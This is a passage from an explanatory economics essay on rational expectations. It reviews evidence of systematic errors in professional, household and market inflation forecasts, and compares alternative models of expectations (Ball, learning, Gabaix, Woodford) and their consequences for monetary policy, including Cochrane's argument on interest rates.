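The late overshoot is harder to justify than the early lag, since by then the information has spread. But economists identify these shocks afterwards, using the full data series. A forecaster in the middle of an episode doesn't know which kind of shock it is or how quickly it will fade.

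*Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (Cai, 2025) finds that professional forecasters both under-react and over-react to news about oil supply that raises oil prices by 10 per cent. At first, they expected output to be 0.1 per cent lower a year later, but it was 0.3 per cent lower. After about three years, they were expecting too large a fall. They over-reacted on consumer prices from the start.

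Cai shows that one rule, expecting the latest effect to continue, roughly reproduces both patterns. Output takes nearly three years to reach its lowest point, so the rule predicts too small a fall while output is declining and too large a fall while it recovers. Consumer prices respond most at the start and then ease back, so the rule always overpredicts their response. Slow-spreading information should also have made price forecasts under-react at first, unless news of an oil shock reaches everyone at once.

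### What a failed test can mean

An economist who uses one of these regressions to test for systematic errors also assumes that the sample is long enough for the usual statistics to be reliable, that forecasters could have known the pattern at the time, that people report what they really expect, and that overestimating inflation is as bad for them as underestimating it. If the forecasts fail the test, the reason could be that one of these assumptions is false. Defenders of rational expectations have questioned all four.

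#### Short samples and changes of regime

Andolfatto and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, of an economy with rational forecasters. The central bank's inflation target shifted about once a decade, typically by around 4 percentage points, and people had to work out the new target from what the bank did. The outcome-on-forecast test is meant to wrongly reject rational forecasts only 5 per cent of the time, but it rejected the year-ahead forecasts in 38 per cent of the simulations.

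The false rejections occurred mainly because inflation and expected inflation change slowly, so 20 years contain few independent observations. Hidden targets mattered less, because the false rejection rate was still 34 per cent when people could see the target. In a simpler version of the model, the rate fell from 41 per cent with 20 years of data to 15 per cent with 125 years.

Failing the test is therefore weaker evidence of bias than it looks. Suppose the test catches biased forecasters 80 per cent of the time. If it wrongly rejected unbiased forecasters 5 per cent of the time, a failure would multiply the odds of bias by 16, but with a false rejection rate of 38 per cent, it roughly doubles them.

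This is a strong reply to regressions of outcomes on forecasts, such as those the Livingston survey failed, but a weaker one to regressions on revisions. The distortion arises when the explanatory variable changes slowly, but individual forecasters' revisions are nearly unrelated from one quarter to the next. When Bordalo and colleagues corrected for small samples, their results hardly changed.

#### Learning about the long run

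Rational forecasters may also need decades to learn how the economy behaves. The economists Leland Farmer, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson point out that professionals follow the data constantly, so delays in getting information probably don't explain their errors. But forecasters don't know the model that generates the data, and above all they don't know how long changes last. Fifty years of data contain 200 quarters but only about five decade-long swings. In the economists' simulations, even forecasters who learn as well as possible make errors that are biased, similar to their previous errors, and predictable from forecast revisions.

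Bordalo and colleagues found that professional forecasters overestimated the three-month Treasury rate by about half a percentage point on average, because rates fell for decades and forecasters kept expecting the fall to slow or stop. A forecaster in 1995 could not have known that the fall would continue for another twenty years.

Farmer and his co-authors studied forecasts of interest rates and economic growth, not inflation. Their results also depend on what forecasters initially believed, which nobody recorded. Learning explains errors that shrink as evidence accumulates, so it is a poor explanation for an error that stays the same size for a generation while conditions are stable.

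#### Errors that change direction

In *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH* (2021), Frydman and Stillwagon ran the regression on revisions separately for 24 professional inflation forecasters between 1969 and 2014 (REH is the rational expectations hypothesis). The coefficients shifted over time, so errors that look predictable afterwards may not have been predictable at the time.

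Suppose a forecaster's coefficient is 1 for twelve years and then drops to −½. By the end of the twelfth year, the forecaster has learned to add each revision to the forecast a second time. The next year, they revise their forecast from 2 to 3 per cent, add the extra point, and announce 4. Inflation averages 2.5, so the correction has increased the error from half a percentage point to one and a half.

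Frydman and Stillwagon don't conclude that the usual models of rational expectations are right, because those models, like most models of over-reaction, imply a stable coefficient. In their view, people know that the economy changes in ways nobody can foresee and revise their methods accordingly. This is a reasonable account of professionals' inflation forecasts, where the individual coefficients are small and differ in sign. But ten stable years would give a forecaster 40 quarterly surveys to learn from, which might be enough to exploit the pattern before it changed. Some forecasters in their sample supplied as few as 50 or so observations, so the warning about short samples applies to their tests too.

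#### Noisy answers

Some forecasts in the surveys are mistakes, and these can look like over-reaction. Among 7,438 individual inflation forecasts, Angeletos and colleagues found 57 with extreme errors, many of which looked like typing mistakes, such as an extra digit. If someone means 3 per cent and types 3.5, their revision is half a point too high and their error half a point too low, which pushes the coefficient towards −1.

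To check whether noisy answers explained the apparent over-reaction, Bordalo and colleagues compared errors in the forecast for one quarter with revisions to the forecast for a different quarter, so that a single mistaken answer could not affect both. Individual forecasters still over-reacted. Noisy answers also can't explain why average forecasts under-react, since random mistakes mostly cancel out in an average.

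Economists also have to decide which outcome to compare forecasts with, because statistical offices revise their figures. Bordalo and colleagues used the first published figures and got similar results with the latest ones.

#### Uneven costs of error

A forecaster may have good reason to report a number that is deliberately too high. Suppose inflation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 5 per cent, and underestimating it by a point is three times as bad for the forecaster as overestimating it by a point. The best forecast is then 4 per cent, because the forecaster should underestimate only one time in four. That forecast will be one point too high on average, even though the forecaster has the probabilities right. Seong and Lee cite a study by Carlos Capistrán which found that the Federal Reserve's staff behaved as though underestimating inflation was worse than overestimating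 it.

If errors in one direction are worse for forecasters than errors in the other, their errors should lean one way on average. Bordalo and colleagues found average errors close to zero for most variables other than interest rates, and for about 60 per cent of individual forecasters the average was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The explanation might apply to the other 40 per cent or so. But it doesn't fit the Bank of Korea, whose errors changed direction depending on whether inflation was above or below target.

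Forecasters may also smooth their revisions to avoid seeming indecisive, which would look like under-reaction. Coibion and Gorodnichenko argue against this explanation because academics, who forecast for the public, under-react less than bank economists, who forecast mainly for their employers. Households also under-react, though they have no reputation to protect.

### Forecasts with money at stake

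Muth's argument about profits implies that people who trade on their forecasts should make fewer predictable errors. Between 1982 and 2009, financial markets forecast the next year's inflation better than households did, but no better than professional economists in a survey. The typical error was about 1.2 percentage points for markets, 1.6 for households and 1.1 for the economists. Market forecasts are also harder to interpret, because bond prices partly reflect the compensation investors want for risk.

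Prediction markets measure expectations more directly. On the American exchange Kalshi, traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if monthly inflation exceeds a given rate. If the contract for inflation above 0.2 per cent costs 60 cents and the one for inflation above 0.3 per cent costs 25, traders think there is roughly a 35 per cent chance that inflation will be above 0.2 but no higher than 0.3. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) used such prices to reconstruct traders' forecasts before 46 monthly releases of consumer-price inflation. Their typical error was 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.33 for a forecast that repeated the previous month's rate.

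Angelini also found no evidence that a surprise in one release led traders to depart from economists' consensus for the next. The coefficient was −0.02, with a margin of uncertainty several times larger. This shows that traders found no obvious pattern in the economists' recent mistakes to bet on. It isn't a direct test for systematic errors, because traders and economists could share the same one.

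After inflation came in 0.1 points above the consensus, traders raised the probability they gave to a monthly rate above 0.3 per cent by nearly 5 percentage points, even after controlling for the new consensus forecast. A survey that collects only single-number forecasts would not show this change in their view of the risks.

### Households that overestimate inflation year after year

Household forecasts are the hardest for defenders of the assumption to explain. During the 2010s, the median household in the Michigan survey usually expected prices to rise by nearly 3 per cent over the coming year, while consumer-price inflation averaged less than 2 per cent. In the European Central Bank's consumer survey for June 2024, the median euro-area household expected inflation of 2.8 per cent over the next twelve months, but the rate in June 2025 was 2.0 per cent.

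That same month, the median euro-area household thought prices had risen by 3.1 per cent over the past year. The actual figure was already public, so this part of the error was about the past rather than the future. Households expected lower inflation over the coming year, at 2.6 per cent, but they were starting from too high a figure.

The explanations that work for professionals' errors don't work well for households'. Inflation was low and fairly steady in the 2010s, so no change of regime pushed errors in one direction, and households had years of evidence to learn from. The errors kept the same sign, which rules out Frydman and Stillwagon's explanation. Typing mistakes have little effect on a median. Michigan respondents answer in whole numbers, but rounding to the nearest one shifts an answer by half a point at most. A family may forecast high because underestimating inflation would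 hurt it more than overestimating it, but that doesn't explain a high estimate of last year's inflation.

Households may be forecasting something other than the official index. The Michigan interviewers ask about prices "on the average" and don't mention an official index, so people may go by the prices they notice most, as Turkish households perhaps do. This is a good explanation for a single year when food and fuel prices are rising fast, but it is less convincing for the median household over a decade, because the official index is itself an average of what households buy.

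Limited attention explains part of the systematic error in households' inflation forecasts. A family loses little if its forecast is off by a percentage point, so it can reasonably ignore the monthly figures, which would make its forecasts slow to change. But inattention would not make them too high every year, because a family can correct a nearly constant error without following the news. It only needs to know that its guesses are usually about a point too high.

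## What to assume when people do err systematically

Households that expect about one percentage point too much inflation every year violate the default assumption, so an economist modeling their saving or wage demands needs another account of how they forecast. But an economist who is free to assume any error can explain any behavior. Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, proposes three criteria for narrowing the choice of error.

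The economist should be able to solve the model, so the people in it can't face an impossibly hard forecasting problem. Their forecasts should also fit the evidence, especially surveys, and depend on what happens in the economy. Where conditions have been stable for a long time, Moll wants forecasts to come close to the truth. After a new policy or a pandemic they can be further off, but they must still respond to the change, or the model is open to the Lucas critique.

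The announced 10 per cent inflation is a useful example for comparing assumptions about how people forecast. Suppose inflation has been 2 per cent for twenty years, the central bank announces 10 per cent from January, and it then delivers 10 per cent every year. Suppose also that output moves by half the forecast error. If people have rational expectations and fully trust the bank, they forecast 10 per cent at once and output stays normal.

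### When a rational forecast is too hard to make

Moll's main argument against rational expectations is that in models with many unequal households, a rational forecast is too hard for anyone to plausibly make. Survey evidence is secondary to his case.

In such models the interest rate depends on how much capital people's savings have paid for, because each extra machine earns less when there are already many. Suppose rich households keep 98 per cent of their wealth until the next year and poor households keep 90 per cent. In one country the rich own all 100 billion dollars of wealth, so 98 billion is left next year. In another, rich and poor own 50 billion each, so 49 + 45, or 94 billion, is left. The two countries have the same total wealth and can have the same interest rate today, but next year the second country has less capital and so a higher rate.

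To forecast next year's rate, people therefore need to know who owns what. To forecast the rate after that, they also need to know who will get richer or poorer, which depends on everyone else's pay and saving. Economists solving these models on a computer may describe the distribution of income and wealth with 100,000 numbers, and under rational expectations every household uses all of them. Mathematicians call the resulting equation the "Monster equation". In Moll's example, a person deciding whether to take out a mortgage would have to forecast the distribution of assets across the United States, or even the whole world.

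The model is hard to solve only because the people in it use the distribution of wealth to forecast. Simulating how wealth moves between households is easy. If people instead forecast interest rates directly, for instance from past rates, the economist can solve the model and still keep all the inequality in it. Moll thinks this may be a rare case where more realism makes a model easier to solve.

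Muth never claimed that people do the economist's calculations, which answers part of this argument. A family might reach a sensible forecast by looking at the fixed rates that banks offer. But the economist still has to work out the rational forecast before assigning it to the family in the model, and that calculation is too hard for the computer. The argument is therefore strongest against using rational expectations as the default in models of unequal economies. It doesn't apply to the announcement example, where the rational forecast is simply 10.

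### Forecasting from past inflation alone

Laurence Ball proposed a modest departure from rational expectations. In his model, people forecast inflation from past inflation alone, ignoring output, interest rates and everything else, but they make the best forecast that past inflation allows. Their errors are systematic because the variables they ignore would have improved their forecasts.

Ball argued that the improvement is too small to matter to a business such as a pizza parlour. He compared the typical error, in percentage points, of three ways of forecasting American inflation a year ahead.

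| Forecast based on | 1960–1999 | 1879–1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Past inflation, output and interest rates | 0.84 | 2.10 |
| Past inflation only, used optimally | 1.09 | 2.40 |
| Last year's inflation, unchanged | 1.16 | 3.11 |

Expecting last year's inflation rate to continue was a good rule after 1960, when a rise in inflation tended to last, but a bad one under the gold standard, when a gold discovery might push prices up once and inflation then went back to around zero. Ball's forecasters make the best use of past inflation, so they adjust to each pattern. When he put the different forecasts into a model in which prices adjust slowly, rational expectations did not fit the data in either period, and expecting last year's rate did not fit before 1914. Optimal use of past inflation was consistent with the data in both periods, although the data before 1914 were too noisy to show much about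 how output affects inflation.

This model handles the announcement less well. Ball's forecasters ignore what the central bank says, so they expect 2 per cent inflation in the first year. Their later forecasts depend on which inflation pattern they are used to. The table applies Ball's estimates for the two periods, with the gold-standard pattern shifted to an average of 2 per cent.

| Year | Actual inflation | Forecast, 1960–1999 pattern | Forecast, 1879–1914 pattern |
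|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 3.2 |

People used to the gold standard would treat each year of 10 per cent inflation as a fluke. At some point they would notice that the pattern had changed, but Ball didn't model when. He assumed that people know the pattern throughout each period, and conceded that this was questionable. If they learned the new pattern in December, they would forecast 10 per cent immediately, as under rational expectations.

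The economist chooses few numbers in this model because the weights on past inflation come from the data. The main choices are which variables people look at and when one pattern replaces another. The model is easy to solve, and its forecasts change once a policy has changed how inflation behaves. But it can't explain households whose forecasts are a percentage point too high every year, because anyone who used past inflation well would have corrected that error first.

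### Learning from a growing record

Models of learning describe how people discover a pattern, which Ball left unexplained. In the simplest version, people forecast the average of all the past values they have seen. They can update this average each year without keeping the old figures, by adjusting it by a share of the latest error, as in adaptive expectations. But here the share, called the gain, is 1/t after t observations, so the forecast responds less to each new error. Economists call this least-squares learning, because the average minimizes the sum of squared errors. In richer versions, people run a regression on several variables and update its coefficients in the same way.

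The growers whose forecasts alternated between 110 and 90 forever would have stopped making errors if they had averaged all past prices. They would still have expected 110 at first and got 90. But the average of 110 and 90 is 100, so the next season they would have expected 100 and been right from then on. Moll reports that under certain conditions this kind of learning leads to rational expectations in the long run. The corrections have to shrink over time, but slowly enough that the effects of early mistakes eventually disappear.

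Expectations can take a very long time to catch up with a new policy. After twenty years of 2 per cent inflation, people who average the whole record expect 2 per cent in the first year of the new policy, 2.4 in the second and 2.7 in the third. In the tenth year they still expect only 4.5, and output is nearly 3 per cent above normal. With a constant gain, people correct a fixed share of their last error each year, which is the same as adaptive expectations. A gain of one half brings the forecast to 8 per cent by the third year.

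The economist has to choose the gain, which is how strongly people adjust their forecasts after an error. No single value suits both calm times and sudden shifts. Economists can estimate the gain from surveys, but the estimate may not hold when policy changes.

Learners can respond to announcements if the economist includes announcements in their forecasting rule. Suppose they have seen the bank announce several changes in inflation and deliver, on average, half of each. When they regress actual changes on announced ones, they get a coefficient of one half, so they expect 6 per cent inflation in the first year. If the bank has never announced a change, they have no data for estimating the coefficient, and the economist must choose their starting belief.

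Moll considers learning a natural way to make forecasts respond to the economy, provided that people learn about prices directly. People who learn only from past prices will never reach the full rational forecast in an unequal economy, but they may settle on the best forecast their limited information allows, as Ball's forecasters do. Learning can also produce booms, since a rise in house prices raises forecasts of future prices, which raises demand for houses.

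### Shrinking the rational forecast

Xavier Gabaix, whose model of inattention Ganong and Noel tested on unemployed households, starts from the opposite end. His forecasters respond to the right things, but not strongly enough. They begin from a default, such as the normal rate of inflation, and move only part of the way to the rational forecast:

forecast = default + m × (rational forecast − default)

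Expectations are rational when m is 1. When m is below 1, people underreact to announced inflation, and more so the further off it is, because each extra year multiplies their response by m again. If m is 0.8 and the default is 2 per cent, people who hear the announcement expect inflation of 8.4 per cent next year, 7.1 per cent the year after and 4.6 per cent in the fifth year. In the first year, inflation is 1.6 points above their forecast and output is 0.8 per cent above normal.

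Besides choosing m, the economist has to decide whether the default changes, which matters more in the long run. If it stays at 2, people underestimate inflation by 1.6 points every year, and the bank can keep output above normal forever. If it moves to 10 once 10 per cent is normal, the error disappears. An economist who keeps the default fixed while studying a permanent change in policy has therefore assumed that the policy can affect output permanently.

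Moll objects that the economist has to find the rational forecast before shrinking it, so when households are unequal, this model is at least as hard to solve as the one it replaces. He suggests shrinking a simpler forecast instead, perhaps one based on past prices. The objection hardly matters in the small models that economists use for inflation.

Gabaix's rule fits some of the evidence, since surveys show that average forecasts respond too little to news at first. But the rule makes every individual under-react, and individual inflation forecasts show little sign of that. The rule also would not make forecasts overshoot later.

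### Beliefs that experience could not rule out

Each rule so far specifies one mistake. *Macroeconomic Analysis Without the Rational Expectations Hypothesis* (Woodford, 2013) reviews several alternatives, including Woodford's own proposal to allow every belief that is close enough to the truth. A belief is close enough if someone with plenty of experience could still hold it, because a finite run of outcomes might happen to fit it.

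He measures the distance with relative entropy. For each possible outcome, he multiplies the probability that people give it by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the true one, then adds up the results. The total is zero if people have the probabilities right, and grows as their errors get larger. The economist chooses the largest total to allow.

Suppose the central bank actually carries out nine in ten of its announcements. If people think it carries out eight in ten, the total is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.04. If they think it carries out half, the total is 0.51. With a limit of 0.05, people can believe the bank carries out anywhere from about 79 to 98 per cent of its announcements, so their inflation forecast after an announcement lies between 8.3 and 9.8 per cent, compared with a rational forecast of 9.2 per cent. If the bank then carries out the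 announcement, output is between 0.1 and 0.8 per cent above normal.

If the bank is certain to deliver, the range shrinks to a single forecast of 10, because Woodford's approach doesn't let people give any probability to something that can't happen, however generous the limit. His approach and rational expectations therefore give the same forecast when an announcement is sure to come true, but differ once there is some doubt.

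The limit also rules out large and lasting errors. When outcomes follow a bell curve, the total for a constant error is the square of the error divided by twice the variance of inflation around its true average. If inflation typically varies by one point, a household whose forecast is always one point too high has a total of 0.5, ten times the limit used here. So the model suits well-informed firms better than the households in the Michigan survey.

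Since many forecasts are possible, Woodford asks what a central bank should do if people hold the beliefs that would hurt most. Take a bank that lets a share φ of each unexpected rise in costs, such as a jump in oil prices, pass into inflation, because preventing it would cost too much output. Let σ be the typical size of these shocks and R the limit on relative entropy. If the shocks follow a bell curve, expected inflation can be wrong by as much as

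φσ√(2R)

With shocks of 2 points, half of them passed on and R at 0.05, that is about 0.3 points. If the bank passes on less of each shock, people's forecasts can be off by less. A bank that fears such mistakes should therefore keep inflation steadier than it would under rational expectations. In Woodford's example it may even be best to hold inflation completely steady, which is never best when everyone forecasts rationally.

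### Putting survey answers into the model

An economist could use survey forecasts instead of choosing a rule for how people form expectations. The economist takes the forecasts as given, works out what people would do if they believed them, and finds the prices at which markets clear. Moll calls this fairly easy to compute, since nobody in the model has to forecast anyone else's forecast. The method also allows people's forecasts to differ, as they do in every survey.

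The economist still has to decide whose forecasts to use. Turkish households' inflation forecasts for November 2025 were 33 points too high, which on the simple Phillips curve implies output 16.5 per cent below normal. Market participants' forecasts were 4 points too low, which implies output 2 per cent above normal. Neither result should be taken literally, but the gap shows how much depends on whose forecasts enter into wages and prices. An economist who estimates normal output from past data will also miss the effect of a constant error. If American households always forecast inflation a point too high, output is always half a per cent below the model's normal level, and the economist will take that lower level as normal.

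Answers can also mislead when people know little about the question. Uncertain respondents tend to give probabilities close to 50 per cent. They therefore seem to expect very high inflation when asked how likely it is to exceed 10 per cent, and very low inflation when asked how likely it is to exceed zero.

The larger difficulty is that last year's survey doesn't show how people will respond to the announcement in December. A model that uses answers recorded under the old policy keeps expected inflation at 2 per cent whatever the bank does, which is the mistake Lucas described. Researchers can instead ask people what inflation they would expect if the bank made the announcement. But they need a new question for every new policy, and people may not know how they would react to a policy they have never seen.

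### Does a higher interest rate lower inflation?

The choice between these rules can reverse a model's advice. Central banks raise interest rates to bring inflation down, but Cochrane (2022) argues in *Expectations and the Neutrality of Interest Rates* that in standard models with rational expectations, a lasting rise in the interest rate eventually raises inflation.

His model has two parts. Output falls when the interest rate exceeds expected inflation, because people spend less, and low output pulls inflation below the rate people expect. With simple numbers, and a normal real interest rate of zero, the parts combine into

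inflation = expected inflation − ½(interest rate − expected inflation)

Inflation and the interest rate both start at 2 per cent, and the interest rate then rises permanently to 3 per cent. The table shows inflation under three assumptions about what people expect.

| Year | They expect last year's rate | They forecast next year's rate rationally | They always expect 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
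| 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −2.1 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

With adaptive expectations, people forecast lower inflation as inflation falls. Their lower forecasts raise the real interest rate further, and inflation falls faster and faster until the bank cuts the rate. With rational expectations, inflation climbs towards 3 per cent and stays there. The higher rate reduces output for a time, but on a forward-looking Phillips curve low output goes with rising inflation, just as high output went with falling inflation in Ball's disinflation. Cochrane concludes that the conventional view depends on people's forecasts being wrong, and doubts that the basic account of monetary policy should need that.

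New Keynesian economists reply that rational expectations do not determine inflation in the first year, so the 2.0 in the table is an assumption. If inflation dropped to zero when the bank raised the interest rate, it would then rise to 1.0, 1.7 and 2.1 per cent, so inflation would be low for several years before approaching 3. In their models the bank brings about this drop by committing to react so strongly to any other inflation rate that inflation would explode, and they assume that people rule this out. Cochrane answers that no central bank threatens to do this, and that a bank able to choose the first year's inflation could lower it without raising interest rates.

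One theory has the government budget determine the first year's inflation. Lower inflation makes government debt worth more in real terms, and higher real interest rates raise the cost of servicing it. If debt equals a year's national output, a one-percentage-point rise in the real interest rate adds 1 per cent of output to the deficit. In this theory, a surprise fall in inflation therefore requires higher taxes or lower spending at some point. This is consistent with the end of Austria's hyperinflation, which came with a budget reform.

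Many central bankers would reply that people expect inflation to match the target as long as they trust the bank. The last column of the table shows this case, in which a higher interest rate lowers inflation without setting off a spiral. If people lose that trust, they go back to learning from the past. Cochrane objects that people in this account keep expecting 2 per cent inflation while it is 1.5, which is a systematic error. The objection is persuasive for a permanent rise in interest rates. If the rise lasts a year or two, people may reasonably treat the low inflation as temporary, and in Rudd and Whelan's simulation, a temporary rise lowered inflation even with rational forecasts.

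Cochrane points out that interest rates stayed near zero for years without the spiral that adaptive expectations predict. This is good evidence against the first column, but it does not distinguish between the other two. He also admits that nobody has good evidence on how interest rates affect inflation when the government budget doesn't change. In his best model without such a change, a higher rate lowers inflation for a while but raises it later.

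### Policy when nobody knows how people forecast

A central bank has to set policy before economists agree on how people form expectations. Woodford suggests looking for policies that work tolerably well under several theories of expectations, even if economists find that one theory fits past data best. A Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, *Boundedly Rational Expectations and the Optimality of Flexible Average Inflation Targeting* (2025), compares policies by how they perform under different theories.

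In one model, some people forecast inflation and output rationally, and the rest learn from the past. Changing the share of rational forecasters and the speed of learning can reproduce or approximate several theories, including Gabaix's. The researchers then look for the policy that best keeps inflation near its target and output near normal.

If everyone is rational, the central bank should aim to keep prices on a set path. After prices rise 3 points too much in a year, it promises 3 points less inflation later, and firms that believe the promise raise their prices less today. If people discount the future as in Gabaix's theory, promises work less well, and the bank should make up for only part of past misses. If everyone learns from experience, the bank gains nothing from promises about later inflation and should act early, before high inflation raises people's forecasts. If forecasts never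 change, it should aim for its inflation target each year and ignore past misses.

The researchers also tested simpler rules in an economy where the central bank sees current conditions imperfectly. The table shows each rule's loss from unstable inflation and output, compared with a plain inflation target. In the middle column, the bank knows that half of people are rational and how fast the others learn. In the last column, it has to choose one version of each rule for 50 combinations of that share and learning speed.

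| Rule | Bank knows how people forecast | Bank doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year average of inflation | +24.6% | +118.0% |
| Two-year average of inflation | −4.5% | +19.8% |
| Path of prices | −23.8% | −22.4% |
| Weighted average of inflation | −25.1% | −24.0% |
| Weighted averages of inflation and output | −35.4% | −31.0% |
| Best possible policy | −36.5% | −35.7% |

The weighted averages give recent years the most weight and older years progressively less. They work well when people are rational, because they commit the bank to making up for part of its past misses. They also work well when people are learning, because learners' forecasts are weighted averages of past inflation. A simple five-year average does badly because a miss counts equally for five years and then drops out.

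A bank that follows the best simple rule without knowing how people forecast gets a gain of 31.0 per cent out of a possible 35.7. But in every version of the model, including those where people forecast inflation only from the past, everyone knows and believes the interest rates the bank says it will set. The researchers defend this by noting that announced rates quickly reach households through fixed-rate loans and asset prices, which professional investors determine. That is plausible for a bank with a good record, but bond investors doubted Volcker for years, and a bank in his position in 1981 could not have counted on the gains in the table.
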